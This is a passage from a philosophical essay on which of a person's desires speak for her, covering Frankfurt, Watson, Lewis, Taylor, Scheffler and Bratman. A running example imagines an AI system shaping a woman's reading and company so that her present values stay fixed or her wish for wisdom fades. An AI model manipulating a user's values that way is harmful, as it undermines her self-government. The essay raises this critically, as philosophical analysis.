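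In *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) treat Huck Finn's protection of Jim as a case of inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment, and the usual examples are bad decisions, such as having a fourth drink. In inverse akrasia, someone does the right thing although she is convinced it is wrong. Huck seems to deserve praise for protecting Jim, even though he had concluded on reflection that he should turn him in. But if that conclusion represented his real self, and his affection for Jim was an outside force that overcame him, he would deserve no more credit than a man whose sneezing happens to wake a family in time to escape a fire.

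Frankfurt has a partial answer. He never required second-order volitions to express a person's moral views, so Huck's belief that he ought to turn Jim in is not itself a volition in favor of doing so. Huck might believe it and be secretly glad that he can't go through with it. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling the owner where Jim is, remembers their time together on the river, and tears the letter up, resolving to go to hell. By then he has taken Jim's side, although he still thinks this is wrong, and Frankfurt can say that Huck's affection for Jim is fully his own. The earlier scene in the canoe is harder for Frankfurt to explain, because Huck reproaches himself for what he has just done, yet already seems to deserve some credit for it.

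How much credit Huck deserves may depend on what moved him. In a 1974 article, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett saw the episode as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and his morality. We should probably praise Huck less if he felt only a pang of pity, which might as easily have led him to spare a thief, than if he was responding to Jim as a friend and a fellow human being, even if he didn't know that this was a moral reason.

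Our approval of the outcome may also be affecting our view of Huck. Suppose a prison guard sincerely believes in treating prisoners with respect and wants that belief to guide him, but enjoys humiliating them and sometimes gives in. His case has the same structure as Huck's. If we are slower to say that his enjoyment represents him, then part of what we admired in Huck was that he did right. Huck's case is therefore strong evidence about normative authority, because he had most reason to protect Jim whatever he wanted to want, but weaker evidence about which of his attitudes represented him.

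### The Rat Man

Freud's patient the Rat Man presents a different problem, because he both loved and hated his father, and neither feeling was simply right or wrong. Velleman argued that the man became ill because he disowned his hatred, and Frankfurt replied that disowning a desire is not the same as repressing it.

The details of the case make Frankfurt's distinction harder to apply. According to Velleman, most of the man's hostile thoughts were available to his consciousness, but he had hidden their meaning from himself. He often thought of harm coming to his father, but he insisted that these were mere "trains of thought", not wishes, and assured Freud that they were foreign to him. Meanwhile he directed his hostile feelings at Freud and at himself.

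Frankfurt would have the patient admit his hostile desire but refuse to let it count. Velleman grants that this differs from what the patient did, but suspects it would hardly have been healthier. He thinks the patient needed to accept the hostility as part of himself, so that his love could mix with it and change it. He also thinks we can accept this without accepting Freud's theories. Nearly everyone has some lasting anger toward a parent, and it is common sense that anger does more damage when people keep it apart from their affection.

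A single patient, whom we know mostly through Freud's interpretation, cannot show that disowning a desire generally makes people ill. Even if disowning desires did make people ill, a desire might be healthy to acknowledge without representing what the person stands for. Velleman's advice also suits some desires better than others. A son's anger may be a response to things his father did, and he could learn something by considering it together with his love. The unwilling addict would learn much less by giving his craving the same attention. The case does show that a volition can misrepresent someone by leaving out an important part of his attitude. Any honest account of how the Rat Man felt about his father has to include the hatred, even if he wished it gone.

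Forgiveness may often involve mixed feelings. *Forgiveness and the Rat Man* (Lippitt, 2015) argues that one important kind, whether of others or of oneself, contains an ambivalence that is hard to reconcile with wholeheartedness. For example, a woman may forgive her brother for spending their mother's savings and still resent it every Christmas. It would be odd to say that she hasn't forgiven him until she disowns the resentment.

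### Lowering the standard

If the authority of higher-order desires came only from their agreement with lower ones, a person could acquire that agreement easily. *It's Easy Being Free*, a critique of theories like Frankfurt's, considers someone whose volitions conflict with the desires she acts on. She could change the desires with enough therapy, but she could also change the volitions. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that changing the volitions may even be more rational, because second-order volitions are arguably more responsive to reasons and so easier to revise. There is also evidence that people facing this kind of conflict readily change how they see themselves. If free will requires only this agreement, it seems too easy to get.

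It is sometimes right to change a higher-order desire to fit a lower one. A quiet woman who has wished for years that she enjoyed parties may decide that there was never anything wrong with preferring a book, and her friends should be pleased for her. But if the unwilling addict stops objecting to his craving because he is tired of losing, his friends will think that he has given up. Both people bring their desires into harmony in the same way, so neither the harmony nor the order of the desires can explain the difference between the two cases.

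Frankfurt could answer that the addict's present volition opposes giving up, so he would now see it as a defeat. That is true, but the quiet woman's volition also opposed her change of mind, and the addict will see giving up as peace once he has done it. The quiet woman was wrong to change her mind if the volition should always win, but if only harmony matters, the addict would do well to give up. This is also a practical problem. If Ruth's wish for wisdom ever began to trouble her, an AI system could restore her peace of mind by helping her become wiser or by letting the wish fade, and the second would take far less work.

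### Depth and integration

Some critics conclude that we should stop looking for a part of the mind that represents the rest. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, an action deserves praise or blame to the degree that the attitudes behind it are integrated into the agent's whole personality. An attitude is well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. It need not be higher-order, and it can as easily be an appetite as a conclusion of reason. Their theory is about praise and blame, but it also yields a rival account of agential authority, on which a desire represents a person to the degree that it is deep and fits with the rest of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists integrated states alongside Frankfurt's higher-order desires as candidates for an agent's point of view.

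A natural test of a desire's depth is to ask how much else in a person's life would have to change if the desire disappeared. Depth in this sense differs from momentary strength. Someone with a toothache wants nothing more than for it to stop, but the desire disappears with the pain and leaves no trace. Huck's affection for Jim passes the test fairly well, because it has grown over many nights on the river and affects how he jokes, worries and feels ashamed. But he has also absorbed his town's beliefs about slavery since he was small. On the whole-self view, then, when he lies to protect Jim, he expresses much of himself, but not all. This seems to describe a divided boy better than calling either his conscience or his affection the real Huck.

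The view also explains why the unwilling addict's craving does not represent him. However strong it is, it conflicts with his love for his children, his pride in his work and his plans for the summer. That conflict could exist even if he had never formed a desire about his desires. If he also has a volition against the craving, the craving conflicts with one more deep attitude, which strengthens the case that it does not represent him. So a second-order volition counts on this view, but it cannot override everything else on its own. The view also avoids a regress, because no attitude has to get its standing from one above it.

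The difficulty with the whole-self view is that people can be deeply attached to things they have good reason to reject. Suppose a man grew up despising foreigners and has recently become convinced that he was wrong. The contempt still affects his jokes, his friendships and many of his memories, while the conviction is a few months old and has changed very little. On the whole-self view, his contempt expresses who he is more than his conviction does. This is plausible as a view about blame, because a sneer that comes from settled contempt is worse than a slip of the tongue. But he is trying to get rid of the contempt, and he could reasonably complain if a colleague treated it as his position. Integration measures how much of a person an attitude expresses, but it seems to leave out how that person is trying to change.

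*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* raises another objection, based on people who do wrong by following their own mistaken judgment. Suppose Huck had overcome his affection and handed Jim over. If the affection was his deeper attitude, the betrayal would express him less than the rescue did, and so he would be less to blame. Yet he would have done it deliberately, for reasons he accepted, after a hard struggle with himself. We might excuse him because of his age and upbringing, but it would be strange to excuse him on the ground that the betrayal was barely his. People's reflective decisions seem to be their own even when they go against most of what they feel.

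Whittingham suggests looking less at which attitude wins and more at how the person decides. On her "horizontal" account, autonomy comes in degrees and depends on how richly someone conceives of a choice and on the range of considerations she brings to it. An addict who can think only about the drug is less autonomous than one who is also thinking about his daughter's dinner, whichever of them gives in. This explains how craving makes people less autonomous, and it does so without ranking their desires. But the account is less helpful for someone who has considered everything and remains divided.

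### Taking a side

Frankfurt has a better reply to the "contenders" argument than the critics' examples suggest. Velleman quotes his claim that when someone identifies with one of two conflicting desires, the conflict becomes one between the person and the other desire. An addict's craving and his desire to refrain compete over what he will do tonight. On this view, his second-order volition is about which of them should win, so it supports one desire without being a third competitor.

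This reply does correct part of Watson's picture. The addict's volition is the reason that taking the drug counts as a loss for him and not merely as the outcome, even though it does not pull him toward a third course of action. A theory that left out people's allegiances would not explain why it is wrong to call contempt the reformed man's position.

A second-order volition can affect what someone does only by competing with his other desires. When an addict flushes his drugs down the sink or gives his bank card to his sister, his volition is moving him against his craving. The craving can also work against the volition, for instance by leading him to skip the meetings that keep up his resolve. First-order desires can oppose each other in the same way. A father's love for his daughter may lead him to dismiss his longing for a quiet evening as soon as she needs a lift home, although he has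 formed no desire about either.

Frankfurt's reply also assumes that the person is the one who takes the side. If the addict's volition only repeats his grandmother's warnings, then something in him is against the craving, but we do not yet know that he is. Velleman explains why it might seem otherwise. In ordinary speech, to identify with someone is to imagine being that person. He thinks that people who identify with one of their motives imagine that they are that motive and nothing else, like the waiter in Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* who plays at being only a waiter. A son who is afraid of his own anger can picture himself purely as someone who loves his father. Velleman calls this self-deception. The description fits the Rat Man, but not the unwilling addict, who admits his craving and fights it. Taking a side can therefore be honest, but an honest volition shows only which outcome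 the addict would count as a defeat. It doesn't show that the volition represents him better than everything that opposes it, or that it ought to win.

Ruth's wish for wisdom gains little from this defense. She is glad to be loyal, so in the vote on the flood fund she already sides with her loyalty over her sympathy for the next valley. Her wish to become wiser doesn't support either one, because she doesn't know which of her convictions wisdom would change. If second-order attitudes get their authority by supporting some first-order desires over others, the authority goes to her loyalty. Her wish does conflict with any attempt to make her present values permanent. But her loyalty doesn't have to involve wanting such an attempt, since a person can be loyal to her neighbors without wanting to be made unable to stop.

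On the whole-self view, we would need to know more about Ruth. Her loyalty comes from thirty years of shared work, funerals and borrowed tools, and without it she would have different friends and probably a different job. If her wish is something she feels for a day or two after reading a good biography, it is sincere but represents her much less than her loyalty does. But if she has long invited people who disagree with her to supper, apologized for votes she has come to regret, and taught her children to do the same, the wish is about as deeply rooted as the loyalty and fits well with her sympathy for outsiders. An AI system that had learned her values only from her votes could not tell which of these was true of her.

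On Whittingham's account, there would be something wrong with the system's plan whether or not Ruth's wish had more authority than her loyalty. If the system arranged her reading and her company so that nothing ever unsettled her, she would have a narrower range of considerations to bring to her next vote, and so would govern herself less well.

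## Authority from valuing

Watson makes the "contenders" argument but still gives some of a person's desires special standing. He thinks they represent her because they come from her judgments about what is worth doing. On this view, Ruth's vote on the flood fund represents her if she judges that her neighbors ought to have the money, whether or not she has any desires about her loyalty.

### Wanting and valuing

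"Free Agency" begins with a difficulty for the familiar idea that people are free insofar as they can get what they want. A kleptomaniac who steals a scarf does so intentionally and does what he wants, so by that standard he acts as freely as a shopper who pays. Watson answers that "what he most wants" is ambiguous. It can mean what he desires most strongly or what he values most, and the kleptomaniac's own desires keep him from doing what he values most.

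Watson takes the distinction from Plato and uses decision theory to contrast Plato's view of reason with Hume's. A decision theorist's rational agent assigns a value to every possible outcome, estimates how likely each action is to produce it, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Hume thinks reason supplies only the estimates and the arithmetic, so a man who cares more about humiliating his brother than about his own health can reason perfectly about how to humiliate him. Plato thinks reason also determines how much the outcomes are worth, and Watson agrees. On Watson's view, judging that something is good can itself motivate a person, while hunger and anger arise whether or not she thinks their objects are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers similarly hold that a judgment about what is good can lead to action without any prior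 desire.

Someone can want a thing without valuing it. Watson's examples are a mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no value in the injury, not even a small value outweighed by the risk of prison. Watson thinks a lasting desire can be like this too. A man who believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil thinks he loses nothing by resisting them. A celibate who has concluded that abstinence would make his life more fulfilling does give something up in his own view, because he thinks sex has some value. More often, a person values what she wants, but less than the strength of her desire would suggest, as when someone watches a third episode although she thinks sleep would do her more good.

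Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, discusses the thesis that people who act intentionally always take what they are doing to be good. Many of its advocates extend it to every desire, so they would say that smashing the racquet must look good to the squash player in some respect, perhaps as revenge. Watson could accept this and keep most of his theory, because revenge can look good to a player who judges it worthless, just as a straight stick in water looks bent to people who know it is straight. But he would have to give up his claim that desires are "mute" about what is good.

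The unwilling addict has some reason to accept a substitute drug even if he sees no value in what he craves. Watson points out that this kind of reason is only a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilizer or a cold shower might do that just as well as satisfying it.

For Watson, whether a desire expresses a person's values depends on its source rather than its object. A man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he needs nourishment or because he enjoys meals. Watson also does not think that people's values always conflict with their appetites. Most people value eating partly because they get hungry, and they would feel they had lost something if they never felt hunger again and lived on tasteless capsules.

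### Two systems

In Watson's terms, a person's "valuational system" consists of the considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs, lead to her judgments about what to do all things considered. Her "motivational system" consists of the considerations that actually move her. The two must overlap a good deal, because we would doubt that someone valued honesty if it never moved her to tell an awkward truth. But they rarely match completely. Watson thinks that a person is a free agent to the extent that she can turn her values into action. Only God, as traditionally conceived, would be entirely free, because his judgment is his only motive. Other animals also have only one source of motivation, their appetites and passions, but they have no values that could conflict with it.

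Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He needs this condition because a desire can distort someone's judgment for as long as it lasts. A man may sincerely judge at two in the morning that he ought to telephone his former wife, though he thought it a terrible idea the evening before and will think so again after breakfast. Watson admits that such episodes make it harder to say what a person's values are, and that a coherent plan of life is something of a fiction for most people. He assumes only that everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

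A calm judgment can still be wrong. Huck Finn, for example, concludes on reflection that he ought to turn Jim in. Counting only calm judgments excludes the telephone call at two in the morning, but it may also exclude what Huck understands best.

A person can disown some of her values, but Watson argues that she cannot disown all of them at once. A man who leaves the church he grew up in may reject its teaching on obedience, and later its teaching on sex, because he has come to think them cruel. In doing so he relies on other values. If he then begins to doubt that cruelty matters, he will need some further value to support the doubt. If he rejected all his values at once, he would have no point of view from which to reject anything, and Watson thinks he would no longer be an agent. This is why Watson calls a person's valuational system her standpoint.

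The argument gives Watson a better answer to the regress than Frankfurt had. Someone can have a second-order volition without caring whether it prevails, but she can't so easily judge that an action is the one most worth doing and then wonder whether this counts in its favor. Still, the argument doesn't protect any particular value, since the man who left his church would have a standpoint even if he rejected everything except his contempt for people who stayed. Watson also allows that a person may have several standpoints, and he is inclined to think that someone whose values are badly enough divided has none.

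Piper thinks that the regress returns as a demand for justification. She objects, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, that calling certain ends defensible does not make them so. Unless Watson specifies to whom and under what conditions a life must be defensible, his account allows a man to center his life on howling at the moon. If Watson is explaining only agential authority, he can accept this result, because a man who would calmly defend howling at the moon does stand for it. But Watson also says that a person's values give her reasons for action, and that claim requires more than the man's willingness to defend himself.

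### Judgment before desire

For Watson, judgments about what to do come before second-order volitions, and often before first-order desires too, since people can come to value something they had never wanted. A woman who reads about kidney donation may conclude that giving a kidney to a stranger is worth the risk, although the idea had never attracted her. She then wants to donate, and because she expects to be frightened, she also wants this desire to prevail over her fear. Both the desire and the volition come from her judgment, so the volition is good evidence of what she values but adds no authority of its own.

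This explanation requires a close connection between judging something good and wanting it, and Watson claims that to think something good is already to desire it. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) debates how the two are connected. In it, Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that people who are exhausted, ill or in despair may see all the good they could do and lack any will to do it. Smith replies that someone who judges an action desirable is either moved to some degree to do it or irrational. He argues that people deliberate in order to act, and that they could not do so if they could coherently think an option desirable and still ask what that had to do with them. Adding a general desire to do whatever is desirable would not help, because we would then have to ask how deliberation produced that desire.

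Smith's weaker connection is enough for Watson. A woman who is too depressed to visit her sister may still value the visit, and we can say that her illness prevents her judgment from moving her. This improves on Frankfurt's theory of satisfaction, which seemed to count a depressed person's lack of any inclination to change as wholeheartedness. But it helps only while she still judges the visit worthwhile. If she also comes to believe that nothing is worth doing, Watson has to argue that she is not in a fit state to say what she values.

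Some judgments that sound like evaluations have no such connection with wanting. Smith's paper in the symposium uses Philippa Foot's example of the etiquette rule that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person. Someone may recognize this norm without caring about it at all, and nobody would call him irrational. Similarly, if Ruth says that wise people care about outsiders, she may only be describing what people call wise, as she might describe good table manners. Her wish for wisdom rests on a judgment in Watson's sense only if she thinks wisdom is worth having.

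David Lewis, another contributor to the symposium, argued elsewhere that a stricter form of the connection conflicts with standard decision theory. In this form, a rational person desires each thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Suppose Anna thinks there is an even chance that going to her cousin's wedding would be good, and an even chance that she will go, and sees no link between the two. If desire matches belief, the strength of her desire to go is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. She then learns only that at least one of these things is true: she will go, or going would be good. Three of the four equally likely possibilities remain, and going would be good in two of them, so her belief that it would be good rises to two-thirds. But her desire to go should stay at 0.5, which no longer matches her belief. In decision theory, that desire depends on how good she expects things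 to be if she goes, and she has ruled out only a case in which she stays at home.

*Desire Beyond Belief* points out that Lewis's argument fails if whether something is good depends partly on the state of mind of the person judging it, because what Anna learns could then change what "good" amounts to for her. Watson can also avoid the argument more simply, because he needs judgments to give rise to desires but never claims that a desire is as strong as the judgment behind it. He devised his theory because people's desires so often fail to match what they value.

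### Desiring to desire

Lewis's theory of valuing reverses Watson's order of explanation. Lewis defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He must then explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He cannot say that valuing something means believing it to be valuable, because his definition would then be circular, so he takes valuing to be a kind of desire. Since people can want things they don't value, he proposes that to value something is to desire to desire it.

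Lewis's example is a thoughtful addict who wants the daze his drug gives him and hates himself for wanting it. Ordinary sobriety doesn't attract him, but he would like it to. Lewis concludes that the addict values sobriety, which he desires to desire, but not the daze, which he merely desires.

For Lewis, conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with a thing, meaning that she has imagined what it would be like as vividly and thoroughly as she can. She can value something without meeting this condition, which is used to determine whether what she values is really a value. Ruth values loyalty if she wants to want what is best for her neighbors. Whether this kind of loyalty is a value depends on what she would want to want once she had fully imagined a life guided by it, presumably including what the families in the next valley lose because of it.

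Lewis and Watson could agree about everything the kidney donor wants and still disagree about why. Watson thinks she wants to be moved by her desire to donate because she judges that donating is worthwhile. Lewis thinks that valuing the donation is wanting to want to make it, which requires no prior judgment. If Lewis is right, we don't have to explain how second-order desires come to represent what a person values, because valuing something is having such a desire. Frankfurt would then have picked out the right attitude, or one close to it, even though he could not explain its authority.

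Michael Smith objected in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the choice of the second order is arbitrary. If someone can desire a thing without valuing it, he can presumably also desire to desire it without valuing it. A young man who joins a bank may find that he wants to want money as badly as his colleagues do, and wish he could stop having this second-order desire. It is not obvious why his second-order desire should reveal what he values and his third-order desire should not. It is natural to describe him as someone who would like to value money less, which favors Lewis, but this description assumes that the second-order desire is the one that counts as valuing. First-order desires can also seem to count, since a father who has never formed a desire about his desires may surely value his daughter's company. Smith concluded that valuing is not a desire of any order, but a belief about what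 one would desire if one were fully rational. Years later, he had changed his mind about much of the book but still accepted a similar theory of value.

Gilbert Harman raised another problem in "Desired Desires" (1993). People can want a desire for the benefits of having it. Suppose an eccentric millionaire offers a prize to anyone who genuinely wants to drink a cup of mud at noon tomorrow. A brain scanner will detect the desire, and nobody will have to drink anything. A woman with large debts would like to want to drink the mud, yet she doesn't value drinking it. Lewis's ideal conditions don't change this. However vividly she imagines the taste of the mud, she will still want the desire, because she wants it for the money.

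Lewis could require that a person want the desire for its own sake. This would exclude the woman, as well as Frankfurt's physician, who wants a craving in order to help his patients. But people can want a desire for its own sake without caring about its object. A student may think it romantic to long for the sea and wish he did, although he sees no point in sailing or even living on the coast. He doesn't value the sea, so to exclude him Lewis would have to add that a person must want the desire because its object is worth wanting, which is the kind of judgment that Watson thinks comes first.

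People can also value something without wanting to desire it. A pianist who has lost the use of her hands may think playing is as worthwhile as ever, but wish she could stop wanting to play because the wanting is painful. Lewis might say that in one respect she still wants to have the desire, and that the pain outweighs this. That could well be true, but we seem able to know that she values playing without assuming it.

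If Ruth wants to become wiser mainly because voters like wise councillors, she wants better values in roughly the way that the woman in the mud example wants to crave mud. We could not then infer from her wish that she sees anything wrong with the values she has.

### Worthy and unworthy desires

In "Responsibility for Self", the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguishes two ways of evaluating desires. A simple weigher compares her desires only by how much satisfaction they would bring. If she is hungry but also wants to swim, she might put off lunch just so that she can do both. A strong evaluator also judges desires as noble or base, or as courageous or cowardly, and can reject one that does not get in the way of anything else. A soldier who is tempted to run away, for example, might be able to escape unharmed and undetected. If he stays because running would be cowardly, no change in his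 circumstances would allow him to give in and still be brave, because being brave partly consists in not giving in.

Taylor's example of a man who overeats shows how little we can learn from a second-order volition alone. The man may see his appetite as degrading and yearn to be someone whose appetites respond to his higher aspirations. A friend then persuades him that the real issue is his cholesterol and whether he can climb the stairs. He still wants his desire for cake not to move him, so his volition is unchanged, but he no longer thinks the desire is unworthy. Taylor leaves open which description is right, though he doubts that anyone could think about all of their desires in the friend's way. He suggests that even a hard-bitten utilitarian may admire a life of clear-sighted calculation as a higher way of living, not just a more satisfying one.

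Strong evaluation supports Watson's claim that a judgment about a desire is not just another desire competing with it. For a strong evaluator, wanting something is not enough to make it good, so when she judges that a desire is base, its strength doesn't count against the judgment. But a strong evaluator can be badly wrong. Huck feels low because he has failed to betray Jim. The man who attributes his sexual desires to the devil has a rich vocabulary for condemning them, and might be better off thinking about them as the swimmer thinks about lunch. Taylor holds that even a person's deepest evaluations are open to re-evaluation.

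### Wholehearted but not for the best

Watson later thought that his theory made people too rational. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he conceded that someone can be fully behind an action that she does not judge to be best. She may do it without qualms because it is fun or thrilling, even though she thinks it a pity that it isn't also the best thing to do.

A surgeon with young children climbs dangerous mountains every summer. In a calm moment in January, he sincerely says that he ought to spend his holidays with his family. In July he gladly goes climbing. On Watson's original theory, his motives conflict with his values, so he is in much the same position as the kleptomaniac with the scarf. But he does not struggle against his love of climbing, and he would be annoyed if anyone offered to cure him of it.

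The surgeon's case would not count against Watson's original theory if the surgeon secretly judged climbing to be best and said otherwise only to sound respectable, as some people do. But if we assumed this whenever someone acted wholeheartedly, we would be inferring people's judgments from their wholehearted actions, and we could no longer use those judgments to explain why the actions were their own.

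In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith suggest distinguishing what is true of a person from what makes her autonomous. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to be moved by her desire to drink, even though the desire is so central to who she is that she would be disingenuous to disown it. They propose that a belief or desire is someone's own, in the sense that others can accurately identify her with it, if it is stable enough to be characteristic of her. One of their examples is a mother who is confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and will explain away any evidence that he isn't, so that her belief is irrational but unmistakably hers. They agree with Watson that autonomy requires evaluative judgment.

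The surgeon's love of climbing is stable, but kleptomania can also last for decades, so stability alone cannot distinguish the surgeon from the thief. We need an account of valuing on which the surgeon values climbing even though he does not judge it best.

According to Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing" (2010), someone who values a thing believes that it is valuable, is liable to feel various emotions about it, and regards those emotions as appropriate. She is also disposed to treat facts about the thing as reasons for action. The belief alone is not enough, since most of us believe that beekeeping and the study of Sanskrit are worthwhile, but few of us value either in this sense. A woman who values her garden worries about it during a drought, thinks the worry makes sense, and treats a dry forecast as a reason to stay home and water it.

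The surgeon meets all of Scheffler's conditions. He believes climbing is worthwhile, he is elated when he reaches a summit and thinks his elation is appropriate, and he treats a week of good weather as a reason to go. He can meet these conditions without believing that climbing is the best use of his summer. The kleptomaniac may be excited by the scarf, but he doesn't believe that stealing it is worthwhile or that his excitement is appropriate. The woman who hopes to win the prize has none of these attitudes toward drinking mud.

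Scheffler's account is less decisive when a person has only some of the elements of valuing. Suppose Ruth believes that the families in the next valley matter as much as her neighbors do, but feels almost nothing when she reads about their losses. Watson would count this belief as part of her standpoint if she would defend it in a cool moment. On Scheffler's account, she does not yet value those families as she values her neighbors, and she may not be able to change this soon, because people can't choose their emotions. Someone in her position who wishes for better values may only be wishing that her feelings matched what she already believes.

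### What the judgment could be about

Ruth's actual wish is less specific, since she cannot say which of her convictions wisdom would change. If Watson is right about the order of explanation, her wish has only as much authority as the judgment behind it, and no extra authority from being about her values. She may have no such judgment. If, for example, she has been reading about a serene old judge and would simply like to be more like him, her wish is one more desire. But she may judge that some of her values are probably mistaken, because she remembers how sure she was about things that now embarrass her. Her wish then belongs to her standpoint as much as her loyalty does. She still cannot doubt all her values at once, because she needs some of them, such as her respect for evidence, to doubt the rest.

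A moral realist would say Ruth is judging that she is wrong about some of the moral facts. An anti-realist needs another account of what her judgment is about.

The most modest proposal is that she is judging whether her values fit together. She could discover, for instance, that her loyalty conflicts with a belief in fairness that she holds more firmly. This proposal requires no moral facts. But if her loyalty fits well with everything else she values, her judgment that she could have better values would be false, however narrow her outlook.

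Ruth could be wrong about more on Lewis's theory. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's description of his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles", and explains that it makes what a person correctly calls good depend on her own attitudes. Ruth's judgment would be about what she would want to want if she had fully imagined the alternatives. She has never fully imagined being flooded out of a house in the next valley, so she could easily be mistaken about this. But nothing guarantees that she would end up less partial. Nolan also quotes Lewis's complaint that ethics is already far too universalistic, and that this betrays our particular affections, so Lewis might well expect Ruth to remain loyal.

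An anti-realist could instead borrow the formula that the philosopher Peter Railton, quoted in Murphy (1999), uses to define what is good for a person. On this definition, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. The second-order desire that matters would then belong to an improved version of Ruth, and her present wish to become wiser would count only as a guess about what that version would want for her.

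On both Lewis's and Railton's accounts, Ruth's judgment can be true. She could still ask why the values she would have after so much imagining or learning would be better than her present ones, and not just different. The anti-realist can answer that she cares about being well informed, but this is one of her present values, and she may care about loyalty more.

*The Primacy of the Passions* takes value to consist in the order and structure that reflection and deliberation impose on desire. On this view, there may be no fact about which values would be better for Ruth until she has reflected. Her judgment would then be more like a commitment to work out an answer than a guess about an existing one. This fits someone who cannot say what she expects to learn, but it leaves her, like Frankfurt's addict, with nothing to check her answer against.

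If what is good depends on Ruth's own attitudes, an anti-realist may be able to use the loophole in Lewis's argument about desire and belief. But then an AI system that controlled what she read and whom she met might make her present values the best ones for her, by changing what she would want even after full reflection, and not just keep her from finding out which values were better. An anti-realist can avoid this result by tying what is good to the attitudes Ruth has now, before the system has changed any, but these include the attitudes she hoped to improve on.

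## Authority from a role in self-government

Even if Ruth had nothing outside her own attitudes to check her values against, she could still ask which of those attitudes govern her life. Some philosophers think an attitude has authority for a person because of its role in how she governs herself, whether or not it is true or about another desire. Bratman gives this role to policies, Velleman to a motive that nobody can put aside while deliberating, and Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, to the identities under which people value themselves.

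### Policies about what counts

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman (2000) thinks a theory of action must explain three features of human agency: people reflect on their motives, they plan, and they see themselves as agents who last through time and can begin a project one year and finish it the next. In his view, the theory should also explain how these features fit with the possibility that human beings are wholly part of the ordinary causal order.

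Plans differ from desires because they settle questions. A woman may want to spend August at the coast and also want to spend it at home, without having to give up either desire. Once she intends to go to the coast, she has to find a room and turn down invitations for the same weeks. A policy is an intention that covers every occasion of a certain kind, such as an intention never to lend money to relatives. Bratman calls a policy self-governing if it settles which desires or considerations a person will treat as giving her reasons when she deliberates, and how much weight to give them. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) uses such policies to explain valuing. In the basic case, to value something is to have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the reasoning that leads one to act.

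Suppose that Daniel's business partner cheated him ten years ago. Daniel still wants revenge, but he has a policy of giving that desire no weight. A company that may hire the partner calls Daniel to ask about him. Daniel would otherwise count the partner's humiliation as a reason to tell the whole story, but because of the policy he leaves it out of his reasoning. He may still mention the fraud, because the company's money is at risk, but he has to ask himself whether he would say as much about a stranger. He still wants revenge, and he may be pleased if he thinks the partner won't get the job.

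Watson objected that a volition only adds one more desire to a conflict of desires. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman accepts this criticism of hierarchies made only of desires but thinks that it does not apply to policies. Daniel's policy determines what his desire for revenge may contribute to his decision about the telephone call, rather than adding another desire to be weighed. If he fails to follow the policy, for instance after a few drinks, he breaks a commitment, whereas if he follows it, his desire for revenge merely goes unsatisfied.

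The reviewer doubts that a policy about a desire can do all of this. Daniel might reason, "I want revenge, and telling them would get it, so I'll tell them." He might also reason, "Revenge would be justified, and telling them would get it, so I'll tell them." Bratman says that the policy excludes both. The reviewer objects that Daniel doesn't mention a desire in the second piece of reasoning, so a policy of ignoring the desire doesn't seem to exclude it. The simplest repair is to make the policy about revenge itself, so that Daniel refuses to count revenge in favor of anything. Policies would then not always be about desires, and they would look less like Frankfurt's volitions. Bratman can accept this, because he doesn't think that policies get their authority from being higher-order.

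Bratman thinks these policies get their authority from holding a life together over time. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, explained personal identity over time in terms of consciousness and memory, and later philosophers have added other psychological ties. The reviewer explains why Bratman gives intentions a special place among these ties. A man's taste for marmalade and his beliefs about geography can both last from twenty to fifty, which gives his life some continuity. A memory does more because it refers back to the person who had the experience, and an intention likewise refers forward to the person who will carry it out. When Daniel leaves revenge out of his answer, he understands himself as following a policy that he adopted years ago with occasions like this one in mind.

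This gives Bratman a reply to the regress objection. The desire for revenge does not speak for Daniel because his policy excludes it, but the policy does not need another policy in its favor to speak for him. It has organized his thinking for ten years, and such organization is a large part of what makes him a single agent over that time. Bratman adds a version of Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction, on which a policy loses its authority if the person's other policies conflict with it in a way that undermines it. An absence of conflict is not enough for Bratman, though it nearly was for Frankfurt, because the policy must also organize the person's thinking. If a woman is too depressed to deliberate at all, her old policy of putting the family business first no longer does this, so it lacks authority even if no other policy conflicts with it.

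### The addict who plans

Christopher Franklin argues that Bratman's strategy fails because too many attitudes connect a person's life over time. An unwilling addict's desire for cocaine can connect his present to his future, since it is a desire that he himself take the drug, and it disposes him to take it. But the desire is still alien to him, so an attitude can supply the connections Bratman needs without having authority.

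Bratman could answer that a craving does not organize a life the way a plan does, but addicts also make plans. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) describes an unwilling addict who plans, and argues that someone can have stable intentions without the resulting actions being straightforwardly his own. Such an addict might put money aside on Monday because his dealer leaves town on Thursday, and tell his sister that he has to work late. His intentions refer forward and back to one another and coordinate his week well.

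The natural reply is that this addict has plans for getting the drug but no policy of treating the craving as a reason. That is probably true, and it explains why he can plan so carefully and still disown what he does. But the reply depends on what his plans are about as well as how well they connect one day with the next. Bratman seems to need both halves of his theory, that a policy has authority for someone because it settles what she will count as a reason and because it does so over time. Franklin concludes that identity over time cannot explain identification at all, but his example shows only that it cannot do so on its own.

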